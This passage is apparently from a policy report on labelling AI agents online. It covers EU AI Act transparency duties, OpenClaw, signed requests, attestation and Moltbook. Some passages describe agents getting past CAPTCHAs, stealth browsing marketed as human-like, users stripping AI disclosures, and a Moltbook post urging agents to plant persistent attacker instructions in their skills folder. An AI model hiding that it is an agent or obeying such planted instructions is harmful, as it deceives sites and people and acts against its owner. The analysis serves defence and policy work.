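*q* < *c*/*e*.

If exposure harms an operator twice as much as disclosure would, the operator does better by not labelling as long as the chance of being found out is below one half. The Zurich accounts went four months without a user voicing suspicion, and when detection is that unlikely, a self-interested operator has little reason to label anything. Operators would have more reason to label if detection improved or if readers stopped minding the label.

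### Readers who ignore labels or trust their absence

Other experiments have found hardly any penalty from labelling. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The labels did not significantly change that effect, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

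Almost 95% of the participants who received a label believed it, so few can have overlooked it. They seem to have judged the argument on its content, which is reasonable when they had nothing else to judge. The result may not carry over to r/changemyview, where much of the persuasion relied on the writer's supposed life experience. Labelling a comment by an invented assault survivor as AI-written would also reveal that the story was false.

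These participants also read a single message with the label displayed, but ordinary readers may never notice a label. X, for example, guarantees the label only on an account's profile, which someone scrolling through replies has no particular reason to open.

Labels can also mislead people about accounts that don't have them. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings. Readers apparently assumed that someone had checked the headlines without warnings. Bot labels could similarly lead people to assume that an unlabelled account has been verified as human.

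How often a reader would be wrong to assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person depends on the share of agents that carry a label. If 200 of a forum's 1,000 accounts were AI agents and 59% of the agents carried a label, the share astral100 estimated for Bluesky, 118 agents would be labelled. A reader who assumed that the other 882 accounts all belonged to people would be wrong about 82 of them. The chance that an account is an agent would be one in five across the whole forum and about one in eleven among unlabelled accounts.

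She could not easily correct the mistake by reading more carefully. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at once and then had to pick out the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, they picked the model 73% of the time. The 82 unlabelled agents would also not be a random sample of the 200. Some of their operators would never have heard of the label, but the rest would include those with the most to gain from having their agents taken for people.

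## The EU AI Act's labelling duty and its voluntary code

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires AI systems to tell people that they are dealing with an AI and to mark the content they generate in machine-readable form. In the European Commission's interpretation, neither duty covers the page requests and clicks that make up most of an agent's work on the web.

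### Who owes which duty

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and releases it under its own name, free or for payment. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT agent, and a travel company that uses the agent to write to hotels is a deployer. A woman who sends an agent to buy running shoes for herself is neither. An agent's operator may be a provider, a deployer or both.

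Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable form and make them detectable as artificial. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it.

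Lawmakers postponed only the marking duty, and only for existing systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving those systems until February 2027 to comply. The amendment that passed, reproduced in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), gave systems on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026. That deadline has passed, so all of these duties now apply. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

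### When an agent must say that it is an AI

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, set out how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

The guidelines apply the first duty to any agent that can interact with the person instructing it or with other people while it makes bookings, handles correspondence or buys things. Interaction means a two-way exchange. A provider often can't predict whether its agent will interact with a person or another machine, so it must build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever interaction with a person is reasonably likely.

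If the shoes don't fit and the agent emails the shop's staff to arrange a return, the email must make clear that an AI wrote it, for example with a label at the top. A signature in the headers of a web request would not be enough, because the Commission rejects marks that people can't perceive at the time. It also rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions. If the woman reads the agent's draft properly and sends it herself, the email needs no disclosure.

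The Commission also expects an agent to disclose the person it is acting for. This goes beyond the wording of Article 50, which requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system. The Commission reasons that people should know who delegated authority to the agent and who answers for what it does. That is sensible for a purchase or a contract, but the rule makes no exception for someone who could have asked a question anonymously without an agent, such as a patient who wants to know whether a clinic offers a certain treatment. A court might well decide that Article 50 doesn't support the rule.

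The Commission lists AI bots on social networks among its examples of systems that must disclose that they are AI, so labelling such a bot is no longer optional for its provider when the bot talks to people in the EU. The Act excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research, and the guidelines give the example of a study testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the University of Zurich's on Reddit might therefore be exempt, although it would still be objectionable under research ethics and the forum's own rules.

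### Chan's argument that actions are outputs

Most of what a shopping agent does involves no conversation. Chan (2025) argued in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* that the second duty, to mark outputs, probably covers this activity too. He published the brief in November, before the Commission had interpreted the article.

Article 50(2) applies to providers of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content" and requires them to mark "the outputs of the AI system". Chan reads the first phrase as defining which systems are covered, and the second as including everything those systems put out. Nearly all AI agents contain a model that generates text, so nearly all of them qualify. To extend the duty to agents' actions, Chan must still show that an action is an output.

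The article doesn't define "outputs", so Chan turns to the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" among its examples of outputs. Buying shoes changes the customer's bank balance and causes a parcel to arrive, and even a request to a weather service makes a server respond. Chan adds that the list of examples is open because the definition introduces it with "such as". He suggests that an output is anything a system infers how to generate from the input it receives. An agent infers from the customer's instructions which shoes to order, so the order would be an output.

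Finally, he argues that software often represents actions as text. A web request, for example, is a few lines of characters, and the article explicitly covers synthetic text.

Chan also appeals to the article's purpose of reducing deception and manipulation. When agents like or share a post, people may mistake the counts for human opinion and act on them. He gives the example of stock prices, which can depend on how popular a stock seems, as in the GameStop trading frenzy of 2021. If agents' actions carried marks, a platform could filter out their likes or report an abusive user to the agent's provider.

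### How the marks would work

Chan's mark could be as simple as an extra line in a web request reading "AI_generated: True". For a click or a cursor movement, the agent's browser could set an indicator that the page can detect. Providers would have to agree on a common format; otherwise, each site would need to look for dozens of different marks.

Somebody could add an unsigned mark to a real person's message to discredit her, or alter the mark to blame a different provider. Chan therefore wants providers to sign the marks with a private key, and points to the draft standard behind Web Bot Auth as a method already in use. He also drafted wording for the EU's planned code of practice that would have committed companies to mark "outgoing requests to web services" and any action in a web browser.

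He concedes that a mark of this kind is extremely easy to remove. Anyone who can edit the request can delete the line, and the purchase or post still goes through. A watermark (a pattern hidden in the content itself) is harder to remove from a picture but hardly works for actions. Requests are short, which leaves little room for a pattern, and they must follow an exact format, so changing a character may make the request fail. A watermark is also too small to hold a digital signature.

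Chan also accepts that sites may not display the mark and that users may ignore it. He expects a mark showing only that an AI was involved to become less informative as AI activity spreads, and Article 50 doesn't require providers to disclose whose agent it was. As with his earlier identifiers, he relies on recipients to create demand by refusing anything unmarked once the law has got the technology built.

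### The Commission's contrary reading

The European Commission rejected this interpretation in July 2026. Under its guidelines, an agent's action needs a mark only if it results in audio, images, video or text that people can perceive. For example, providers need not mark "a web request or browser action", the two kinds of action that Chan had singled out.

The Commission has the stronger argument about the wording. The definition that Chan relies on lists content and decisions as separate kinds of output, and Article 50(2) mentions only content. The article's exceptions, such as the one for standard editing, also make sense for documents and pictures but not for purchases. Chan's definition of an output is also too broad. He acknowledges that it includes the probabilities a model calculates for each possible next word, and he excludes them only because marking them would serve no purpose.

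His point about text is harder to dismiss, since a programmer can read a web request. But the duty exists to help people tell artificial content from other content, so the Commission's guidelines exclude source code, configuration files and messages between machines that no person sees. When an agent posts a review, the provider must mark the words of the review but not the request that sends them to the site.

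Neither duty seems to cover likes by AI agents, the case that worried Chan most. A like is not audio, an image, video or text in the Commission's sense, and it probably isn't a conversation either. A thousand agents could like the same post without either duty applying, and the number people see beside the post can mislead them.

The table applies the guidelines to some things an agent might do. Entries marked "probably" are inferences, because the Commission does not discuss those cases.

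| What the agent does | Must it disclose that it is an AI? | Must the provider mark the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Loads a shop's page or clicks "buy" | No | No |
| Emails the shop's staff | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiates with the shop's own AI agent, with no person reading | No | No |
| Replies to people on a social network | Yes | Yes, unless the reply is only a word or so |
| Likes a post | Probably not | Probably not |
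| Submits code to a project | Only if it also talks to the maintainers | Not for the code |

Signing web requests therefore remains voluntary in the EU, and a company that sends its agents out unsigned does not break Article 50.

### What companies gain by signing the code

The code of practice doesn't cover agents' actions either. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the section for providers deals with AI-generated audio, images, video and text, and the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Independent experts wrote the code, with more than 187 participants, and published the final version on 10 June 2026. Their March version, *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), left questions about the scope of the law to the Commission's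 guidelines.

Providers that sign the code promise to mark content with both digitally signed information attached to the file and a watermark in the content itself. They must also offer a free way to detect their marks. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, reports that signatories' detection systems must work together by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each company's tool in turn.

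These marks could help a forum find posts by agents. In text, a watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words, and it stays in a post whether the agent ran on a company's server or on somebody's laptop. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's text. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into the forum posts the same watermark, so the mark shows where the words came from but not whether an agent is running the account. Watermarks are also unreliable in short text, which includes many social media replies, and the March draft made an exception for very short passages.

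The main benefit of signing is convenience. The Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the code adequate on 8 and 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), so a signatory can use it to show that it complies with the law. Regulators will mostly check whether a signatory has kept its commitments under the code. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods, ideally by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information. Regulators may also reduce a signatory's fine, but they can still find that it broke the law, because following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

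The code covers only marking content and labelling deepfakes and public-interest text. It gives no guidance on the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, the part of Article 50 that affects agents most.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the voluntary code, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Most of the large companies whose agents browse the web are on the list. Amazon, Perplexity, xAI and Moonshot (the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models) are not.

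### How the law treats open-source systems

The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from Article 50. Anyone who publishes a complete agent under an open licence, even for free, is its provider and must build in the disclosure and the marks. The duty doesn't extend to components, such as a model's files or a tool for connecting a model to a browser, because publishing only these doesn't count as releasing an AI system. The European Commission encourages developers of such components to add marks at the level of the model but doesn't require it.

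The law is least clear about a person who combines the components into an agent at home. The exemption for personal use frees her from a deployer's duties but doesn't mention a provider's, and the guidelines treat an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use as that chatbot's provider. If the same reasoning applies to a hobbyist, she would have to make her agent tell everyone it writes to that it is an AI, and few hobbyists are likely to know this.

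A provider is also responsible for a system only in the form it released. Suppose a volunteer in Spain publishes an open-source agent that begins every email by saying it is an AI. A user in Belgium deletes that instruction, which may mean removing one line, and has the agent write to strangers in his name. The volunteer has complied with Article 50. The user has no duty as a deployer if his purposes are personal, and it is doubtful whether deleting a line makes him the provider of a new system. Other laws, such as those against fraud, may still apply to him.

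Even when someone has clearly broken the rules, an authority must find them before it can act. A large company has a registered address and a product that officials can test, as Chan suggests they should. An open-source agent may have anonymous authors and thousands of altered copies on private computers. The Act applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, but the guidelines say that unforeseeable or unauthorised use there should not by itself bring a foreign provider under these duties.

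The fines are also a weak threat to small projects. A small company's maximum fine is the lower of the two limits, so a start-up with a turnover of €200,000 would risk at most €6,000. Large providers that offer agents to the public risk much larger fines, and most of them already disclose at least some of what their systems do.

### California's bot law and official work on agent identity

California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019, long before agents based on language models appeared. It forbids using a bot to deceive a person in California about whether they are dealing with a machine, if the aim is to mislead them about the content of the communication in order to influence a sale or an election. Disclosing the bot is a complete defence.

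The Californian law applies to whoever uses the bot, so it covers someone who removes the disclosure from an open-source agent and uses it to sell fake tickets. Article 50 places the duty to disclose on the agent's provider. California requires proof that the user intended to deceive, whereas a provider can break the EU rule without meaning to mislead anyone. California also defines a bot as an account on which almost none of the activity comes from a person, so an agent that occasionally uses its user's account would probably not count.

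Neither law gives an agent an identifier that a site can check. Official work on such identifiers is at an earlier stage. NIST's tenets on traceable agents are design guidance, not law. China's national registration system is the most developed of these efforts.

The European Commission suggests in a footnote to its guidelines that digital identity wallets could hold signed statements of who an agent is and what it may do. EU countries are introducing these wallets, which store official credentials that other parties can verify, and the Commission has proposed a version for businesses. With such a statement, the agent that emails the shop about a return could prove that the customer had authorised it, much as in the delegation scheme that South and colleagues designed. The guidelines present this as one way for an agent to disclose itself, and providers may choose another.

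## Open-source agents and agents run on people's own machines

Signatures on web requests and the duties in EU law both depend on a company that builds or runs the agent. OpenClaw, the personal agent that spread fastest in early 2026, often has no such company, because anyone can download its code, change it and run it on their own computer. Rijo reports that Cloudflare's framework for telling an agent's users apart covers only remotely hosted agents and treats local ones such as OpenClaw separately.

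### How people install and run OpenClaw

Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in late 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, one user's account of his first year with it, attributes its success to being free and open source. The user installs it from the command line, which takes some patience, and gives it tasks through Telegram or WhatsApp. It runs on most devices, even an old Android phone. The Mac mini, a small desktop computer, became so popular for running it that the versions with more memory sold out.

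OpenClaw needs a language model to decide what to do. Users can pay a model developer for each request or run an open-weight model on their own machine. Some used their existing chatbot subscriptions, until Anthropic stopped allowing this with Claude. Xataka considers local models a difficult option because of rising prices, so most users probably depend on a company's model even though they run the agent themselves.

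In mid-February 2026, OpenAI hired Steinberger and the project moved to an independent foundation. A month later, people were queuing in Shenzhen to have the agent installed. Xiaomi and LG have since built their own agents on it, and these companies, at least, could label their products.

OpenClaw installations are hard to count because nobody has to register one. At one point, 42,000 badly secured copies were reachable from the open internet. By the end of January, about 17,000 people had registered agents on Moltbook, a social network built around OpenClaw. The total number of users is probably well above either figure.

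### What a site sees when OpenClaw visits

OpenClaw normally opens a separate copy of Chrome, or a similar browser, on the user's machine. According to its browser documentation as of May 2026, the agent can instead attach to the Chrome window where the user is already logged in to her accounts. She must first turn on remote debugging, which lets another program control the browser, and approve the connection. A later version adds that, on a Mac, she can copy chosen cookies into the agent's separate browser.

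The table shows how these choices affect a site, assuming that the user's own computer is at home.

| Where the browser runs | Network address the site receives | Logins the agent can use | Who could sign the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate browser on the user's computer (default) | The user's | Those made or copied into that browser | The user |
| The user's own Chrome | The user's | All her current ones | The user |
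| Browser rented from a hosting company | The host's, or a residential proxy's | Those made in that browser | The host or the user |

OpenClaw's documentation describes no setting that adds a label or signature to the agent's requests. OpenClaw tints its separate browser orange by default so that users can tell it from their own, but websites don't receive this colour.

OpenClaw also comes with written guidance for the agent to hand logins and CAPTCHAs to the user, but a shop can't rely on this guidance to ensure that a person takes over. In the experiment by Fayolle and colleagues, OpenClaw got past two kinds of CAPTCHA with at least one of the models they tried.

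OpenClaw sends Chrome's user agent string because it uses Chrome, so a site that relies on user agent strings and IP addresses will mistake it for a person. Researchers have still been able to identify it by its browser traits. Eggert therefore goes too far in *Stop fighting bots make them citizens*, both in accusing OpenClaw and Comet of disguising that they are bots and in calling the traffic of such agents technically indistinguishable from a person's.

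Browser Use, a framework for building agents that operate web pages, is a better example of deliberate disguise. Its open-source version leaves a site in much the same position as OpenClaw does. The company behind Browser Use also runs a cloud version and could sign its requests, but it advertises that its agents browse like humans. So having an operator that could sign an agent's requests doesn't make signing likely.

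### Why schemes built around operators miss these agents

Suppose the woman who wants running shoes installs OpenClaw and an open-weight model on her own computer. Her browser contacts the shop without going through any company's server, so no company can sign the request.

OpenClaw's foundation might try to get round this by putting a private key into the program, so that every copy signed its own requests. But the code is public, so a scraper's owner could copy the key and sign his requests as OpenClaw, and the shop would find the signatures valid. If the foundation replaced the key in the next release, he could copy the new one. Scrambling the key wouldn't help, since the program has to unscramble it before use and anyone can follow the same steps.

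The foundation could instead keep the key on its own server and sign requests that users' copies submit. This would keep the key secret, but the foundation would learn which sites each user visits, something many people install a local agent to avoid. It also could not reliably tell whether a submitted request came from OpenClaw or a program imitating it.

An unsigned label needs no secret key. OpenClaw's foundation could, for example, add the word "OpenClaw" to the agent's user agent string. A user could then delete the word from her copy, or download a copy that someone else had already altered. EU law requires whoever publishes a complete open-source agent to make it tell people they are talking to an AI, but users can remove that disclosure in the same way.

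The remaining party with some control is the model's developer, who could close the user's account for abuse if she pays for a commercial model. Anthropic's decision about subscriptions shows that model developers can also set conditions on how people use OpenClaw. An open-weight model removes even this control, because she needs no account to run it. In either case, the developer can't sign the agent's requests, because they leave from the user's browser.

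### People who would label their agents if it were easy

Many hobbyists and small developers have no reason to hide their agents and would gladly identify them if that meant fewer CAPTCHAs. They can already do so with Web Bot Auth by signing under their own domain. Cloudflare tells developers to generate a key pair, convert the public key to a standard format with a separate tool, and host a key directory on the web. Someone who runs a website can do this in an afternoon, but a person who only wants help with shopping would first need a domain and somewhere to host the file.

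Some tools do part of the work for the user. Lightpanda, a browser made for automation, signs every request once the user supplies a private key, according to Kiboigo's *Web Bot Auth Support in Lightpanda*. OpenClaw users can install an add-on, described in *OpenBotAuth* on the agent's add-on store, ClawHub, that generates the keys, registers the agent and signs its web requests. OpenBotAuth comes close to the free service that Chan and his co-authors had in mind for agents run at home, except that users have to find it themselves. They also have reason to be careful, because an audit by Koi Security found that 341 of the store's 2,857 add-ons, about one in eight, were malicious.

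A key helps the user only if the shop gives weight to its signature. The shop has heard of the company behind chatgpt.com, but it doesn't know a hobbyist who signs from their own domain. Verified lists are meant to help shops with signers they don't know, but their operators designed them for services. Biometric Update reports that Cloudflare's directory gets about 50 applications a week. At that rate, the owners of those 42,000 exposed installations would take about 16 years to apply. Automatic checks could speed this up, but a shop would learn little about how any one person's agent behaves from a list of tens of thousands of individuals with no track record.

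A personal key also lets sites match their records of its owner's visits, which is why Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to one person. Home computers are also poor places to keep keys. Xataka mentions a flaw that let an attacker take control of an OpenClaw installation with a single click. Such an attacker could sign requests as the owner for as long as the key remained valid, and the owner would have to account for them.

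Cloudflare has proposed readable names for people without a suitable domain. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* gives the example `research.example.cloudflare.pay`, which would show a merchant the organisation behind an agent. Reservations opened on 4 August 2026. Cloudflare promises that declaring an identity will be "completely optional" for agents, but businesses will be free to require it. It compares agents that decline to visitors using a VPN, who aren't inherently untrustworthy but "need to prove themselves more". For a home user, the name would be simpler than running a key directory, but she would depend on Cloudflare for her agent's identity.

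### Signing by hosting companies

Some copies of OpenClaw run on a company's servers instead of the user's computer. Cloudflare's *Browser Run* page links to Moltworker, a set of adapted scripts from January 2026 for running the agent on Cloudflare's platform. Other users keep OpenClaw on their computer but rent a browser that runs on a company's servers. In both cases, the company's machines contact the site, and the company can sign the requests without any effort from the user.

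Browserbase, which rents out browsers, has worked with Cloudflare on such signatures. It compares them to a passport and concedes that a passport's usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. Working through companies like Browserbase is probably the quickest way to cover many small developers, because one company's decision applies to all its customers.

A host's signature identifies the host, as with Amazon's AgentCore, so a shop that has trouble with one customer's agent may block the host's other customers too. Hosts also have mixed interests. OpenClaw's documentation on connecting the agent to hosted browsers describes Browserbase as offering "built-in CAPTCHA solving, stealth mode, and residential proxies". A host that sells both signed identification and ways to avoid detection lets its customers choose which to use on each site. Customers who don't want the host to sign for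 them can also move the browser back to their own computers.

### People and companies that prefer not to label

Some users will leave the label off even when adding it takes no effort. They may not want shops to know that they delegate their errands, or they may have found that some sites, such as Amazon, turn labelled agents away. Making labels easier to add won't persuade these users, but those with only a weak preference might keep a label that is on by default, like the line Claude Code adds to credit itself.

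OpenClaw could label its traffic by default by adding a few words to the user agent string. Those words would be easy to copy, but an impostor would gain little from a label that gets it blocked, so even an unsigned label would be fairly reliable when present. The label would have to apply only to tabs the agent controls. Otherwise, if someone let OpenClaw use their own Chrome browser, shops would treat them as an agent even when they were browsing by themselves.

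If OpenClaw included an identifying string by default and many sites used it to block the agent, users would look up how to remove the string, and somebody would publish a version without it. A project that depends on volunteers and goodwill therefore has little reason to introduce such a default. The default would last longer if sites gave labelled agents something in return, such as guest access or fewer CAPTCHAs.

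Companies' in-house agents need a different approach. A retailer might run OpenClaw, or an agent it built itself, to check suppliers' stock and competitors' prices. It already has a domain, technical staff and a legal department, so it could sign every request from one server at little cost and without exposing any employee. A supplier can require identification in its contract with the retailer. The retailer has no such contract with a competitor, and will not want to reveal that it is reading the competitor's prices. Sites without a contract can press such companies to identify their agents only by making anonymous visits slower or less useful than signed ones.

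### Malicious operators and device attestation

A fraudster will not label his agent to get fewer CAPTCHAs, unless the label helps him impersonate someone else. Labels can still narrow the search for fraudsters by excluding honest agents, but an honest label doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because attackers can take over the agent that carries it. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports 3,378 malicious posts among 228,684 on Moltbook. One urged agents to download a file into the folder where OpenClaw keeps its skills, so that the attacker's instructions would remain after the conversation ended. An agent that obeyed would then misbehave under its owner's name.

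Device attestation is the only proposed remedy that doesn't rely on the operator's goodwill. A chip in the computer holds a private key that even the computer's owner can't extract. The chip signs a statement about which software is running, and the site checks the signature against keys published by the manufacturer. This works even when the agent's code is public, because the secret is in the hardware, not the program. An online shop could admit only unaltered copies of OpenClaw, with the label intact.

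Attestation requires somebody to decide which versions are acceptable. A user who fixed a bug in her own copy would fail the check just like one who had removed the label. So would people whose device has no suitable chip, or whose operating system isn't on the approved list. Open-source software is valuable largely because people may change it, and attestation would penalise them for doing so. In 2023 Google proposed an attestation system for browsers, called Web Environment Integrity, but dropped it within months after rival browser makers and others objected that it would harm the open web.

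The protection would also be incomplete. When OpenClaw attaches to the user's own Chrome, the browser is unaltered, so a chip that confirms Chrome is genuine would still do so while an agent controls it. Chrome asks the user to approve the connection, so it could also report the connection to the site. But an agent could avoid that report by controlling the mouse and keyboard through the operating system, and the site would then need a report on everything else running on the machine. Requiring this might be defensible for a large bank transfer, but for buying shoes it would intrude on every customer to catch the few using agents.

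### Moltbook and the difficulty of proving that a participant is an agent

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where agents post and people may only watch. Unlike most sites, it needed to stop people from posting.

Moltbook at first had no way to check whether an AI had written a post, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending an ordinary web request. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A simple loop could register millions more. For a few days, a stranger could also post in any agent's name, because the database exposed every agent's access token.

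Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people, using the timing of their posts. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, typically of four hours or more, to check the forum and perhaps post, whereas people prompt agents at irregular times. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

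Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had made Moltbook famous, including agents' talk of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account.

These percentages are rough, partly because Li could classify fewer than a fifth of the 55,932 accounts. The others had posted too little. Timing can also mislead. An agent on a laptop stops whenever its owner closes the lid, which makes its timing irregular even if nobody prompts it, and a person who posted on a timer would look autonomous. Li's best evidence comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much larger share than overall.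 This suggests that irregular accounts had attentive owners, though an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the posts.

In early February, Moltbook began requiring agents to pass a test before they could post. The worst flood of spam, in which one account published 4,999 posts in one minute, was already over. 10a Labs found that a person could pass the test by hand, or give it to a language model and then post through a script.

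Browser Use has built a harder test for its own sign-up page, described in *Prove you are a robot*. The visitor has to solve a mathematics problem within a time limit. Its numbers are spelled out in a randomly chosen language, and its text is broken up by odd capitals and symbols. Few people could do this unaided, but anyone can paste the puzzle into a chatbot. Passing the test therefore shows only that the visitor has access to a language model, as most people with a phone now do.

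On Moltbook, people could win attention or promote a cryptocurrency by pretending to be agents. People rarely do this elsewhere because they have nothing to gain. If shops start to offer agents lower prices or faster service, customers will have a reason to pose as software, and a signature won't expose them because a person can hold a signing key as easily as a program can.

The question may not have a definite answer for a particular post. 10a Labs points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that follows its owner's detailed instructions every four hours is automated, but its opinions are largely the owner's.

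Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* quotes a post in which Meta's Vishal Shah valued the site as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". The claim about owners is more credible than the claim about verification. A site can ask an owner to claim an account and then hold them responsible for what it does, whether they or their software wrote the words. When an order is disputed, a shop mostly needs to know who is responsible for it.

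## How market structure affects who adopts labels

Whether labelling an agent is worthwhile for its operator depends partly on what sites assume about unlabelled visitors. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sellers may reveal the quality of their goods even when no law requires it, because buyers take silence as a sign of low quality.

Suppose many sellers each know the quality of their goods, on a scale from 0 to 100, and can prove it at no cost. If nobody discloses, buyers assume that goods are average and pay for a quality of 50, so every seller above 50 gains by proving its quality. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers average 25, which gives those above 25 a reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until almost every seller has disclosed.

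It fails for AI agents because a site mistakes an unlabelled agent for a human customer. Suppose a person's visit is worth 100 to a shop, agents' visits are worth anything from 0 to 100, spread evenly, and the shop treats every unlabelled visitor as worth the average for unlabelled visitors. If one visitor in 300 is an agent, as Packer estimated, that average is about 99.8, so only the 0.2% of agents worth more than that gain by labelling themselves. If half of all visitors were agents, about 27% of the agents would label themselves, and if nine in ten were, about 63% would. As agents become more common, an unlabelled visitor is more likely to be an agent, but people never carry labels, so an unlabelled agent can always benefit from being mistaken for a person.

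### When a label pays for itself

The following model is illustrative, and its figures are invented. An operator labels its agent if

*N* × *v* × (*d* − *b*) > *F*

where *N* is the number of visits the agent makes in a year, *v* is what a successful visit is worth to the operator, *d* is the share of visits that sites refuse when the agent is unlabelled, *b* is the share they refuse when it is labelled, and *F* is the yearly cost of labelling.

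Suppose a successful visit is worth $0.02 to the operator, sites refuse 25% of visits by an unlabelled agent and 10% by a labelled one, and labelling costs $5,000 a year. The label then saves 15 visits in every 100, which is worth an average of $0.003 per visit, so the operator breaks even at about 1.67 million visits a year. If sites refuse labelled agents at least as often as unlabelled ones, labelling loses money however many visits the agent makes.

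The table shows how other parties' decisions change the result.

| Situation | *d* | *b* | *F* | Break-even visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 25% | 10% | $5,000 | 1.67 million |
| A site that receives 10% of the visits blocks all labelled agents and catches half of the unlabelled ones | 27.5% | 19% | $5,000 | 2.94 million |
| The same site catches no unlabelled agents | 22.5% | 19% | $5,000 | 7.14 million |
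| A hosting company signs by default, at a cost of $50 per customer | 25% | 10% | $50 | 17,000 |
| A traffic filter that handles a quarter of the visits refuses 60% of unlabelled agents and 10% of labelled ones | 33.75% | 10% | $5,000 | 1.05 million |
| The same filter blocks all labelled agents by default | 33.75% | 32.5% | $5,000 | 20 million |

A site that blocks every agent it recognises, as Amazon tried to do with Comet, discourages labelling most when it is bad at detecting unlabelled agents, because those agents can still get in. In the model, an operator labels its agent either everywhere or nowhere. In practice, an operator can choose to label its agent only on sites that welcome agents, so the sites that want to refuse them receive the fewest labels.

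The filters in the last two rows are equally good at detection but have different defaults. On pages with advertising, the default that Cloudflare announced for new sites resembles the last row. Lee and Becker justify it by arguing that an ad shows the owner meant a person to see the page. On such pages, a signature mainly makes an agent more certain to be blocked.

A small shop can do little by itself to encourage labelling. If a shop that receives one visit in a thousand refused 60% of unlabelled agents, the break-even point would fall only from 1.67 million to 1.66 million. The shop would bear the full loss from wrongly turning away people, while other sites would get most of the benefit of any extra labelling.

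The break-even point also depends on the value of a visit. If each visit were worth $0.20, perhaps because the agent earns commissions on purchases, it would fall to about 167,000. The model leaves out legal duties and people's reactions to labels. In the experiment with sales calls, those reactions cut sales by about four-fifths. The model also counts only the operator's own gain. A forum reader benefits from knowing that a post came from an agent but pays the operator nothing for the label, so operators will label less than would be best for everyone.

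### A few large operators

Meta and OpenAI made about three-quarters of the agent requests that HUMAN recognised in October 2026. For an operator with a billion visits a year, the fixed cost of labelling hardly matters, because each percentage-point drop in refusals from using a label is worth $200,000. It will label its agent wherever sites treat labelled agents even slightly better. It can also bargain for better treatment, because a shop that refuses a popular agent may lose customers to a shop that admits it.

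When a few companies run most agents, their decisions alone could get most agents labelled. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect this concentration to be the default outcome, because the large platforms already have users, can train agents on records of how those users work, and can buy or undercut smaller rivals. They warn that such agents would serve the platform first, for example by steering people towards companies that buy its advertising. With a label, the shop would know whose agent had arrived, but the customer still wouldn't know whether the agent had chosen the shop for her benefit.

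### A dominant site with its own agent

A site's willingness to refuse agents depends on whether the agents' users then visit the site themselves. Suppose a shop earns *m* on a sale and a further *a* from advertising when the customer visits the site herself. If the shop refuses her agent, she visits and buys with probability *r*. Refusing is more profitable when *r*(*m* + *a*) > *m*. If the sale earns $3 and advertising earns $1 (again, invented figures), this means more than 75% of these customers must visit and buy themselves.

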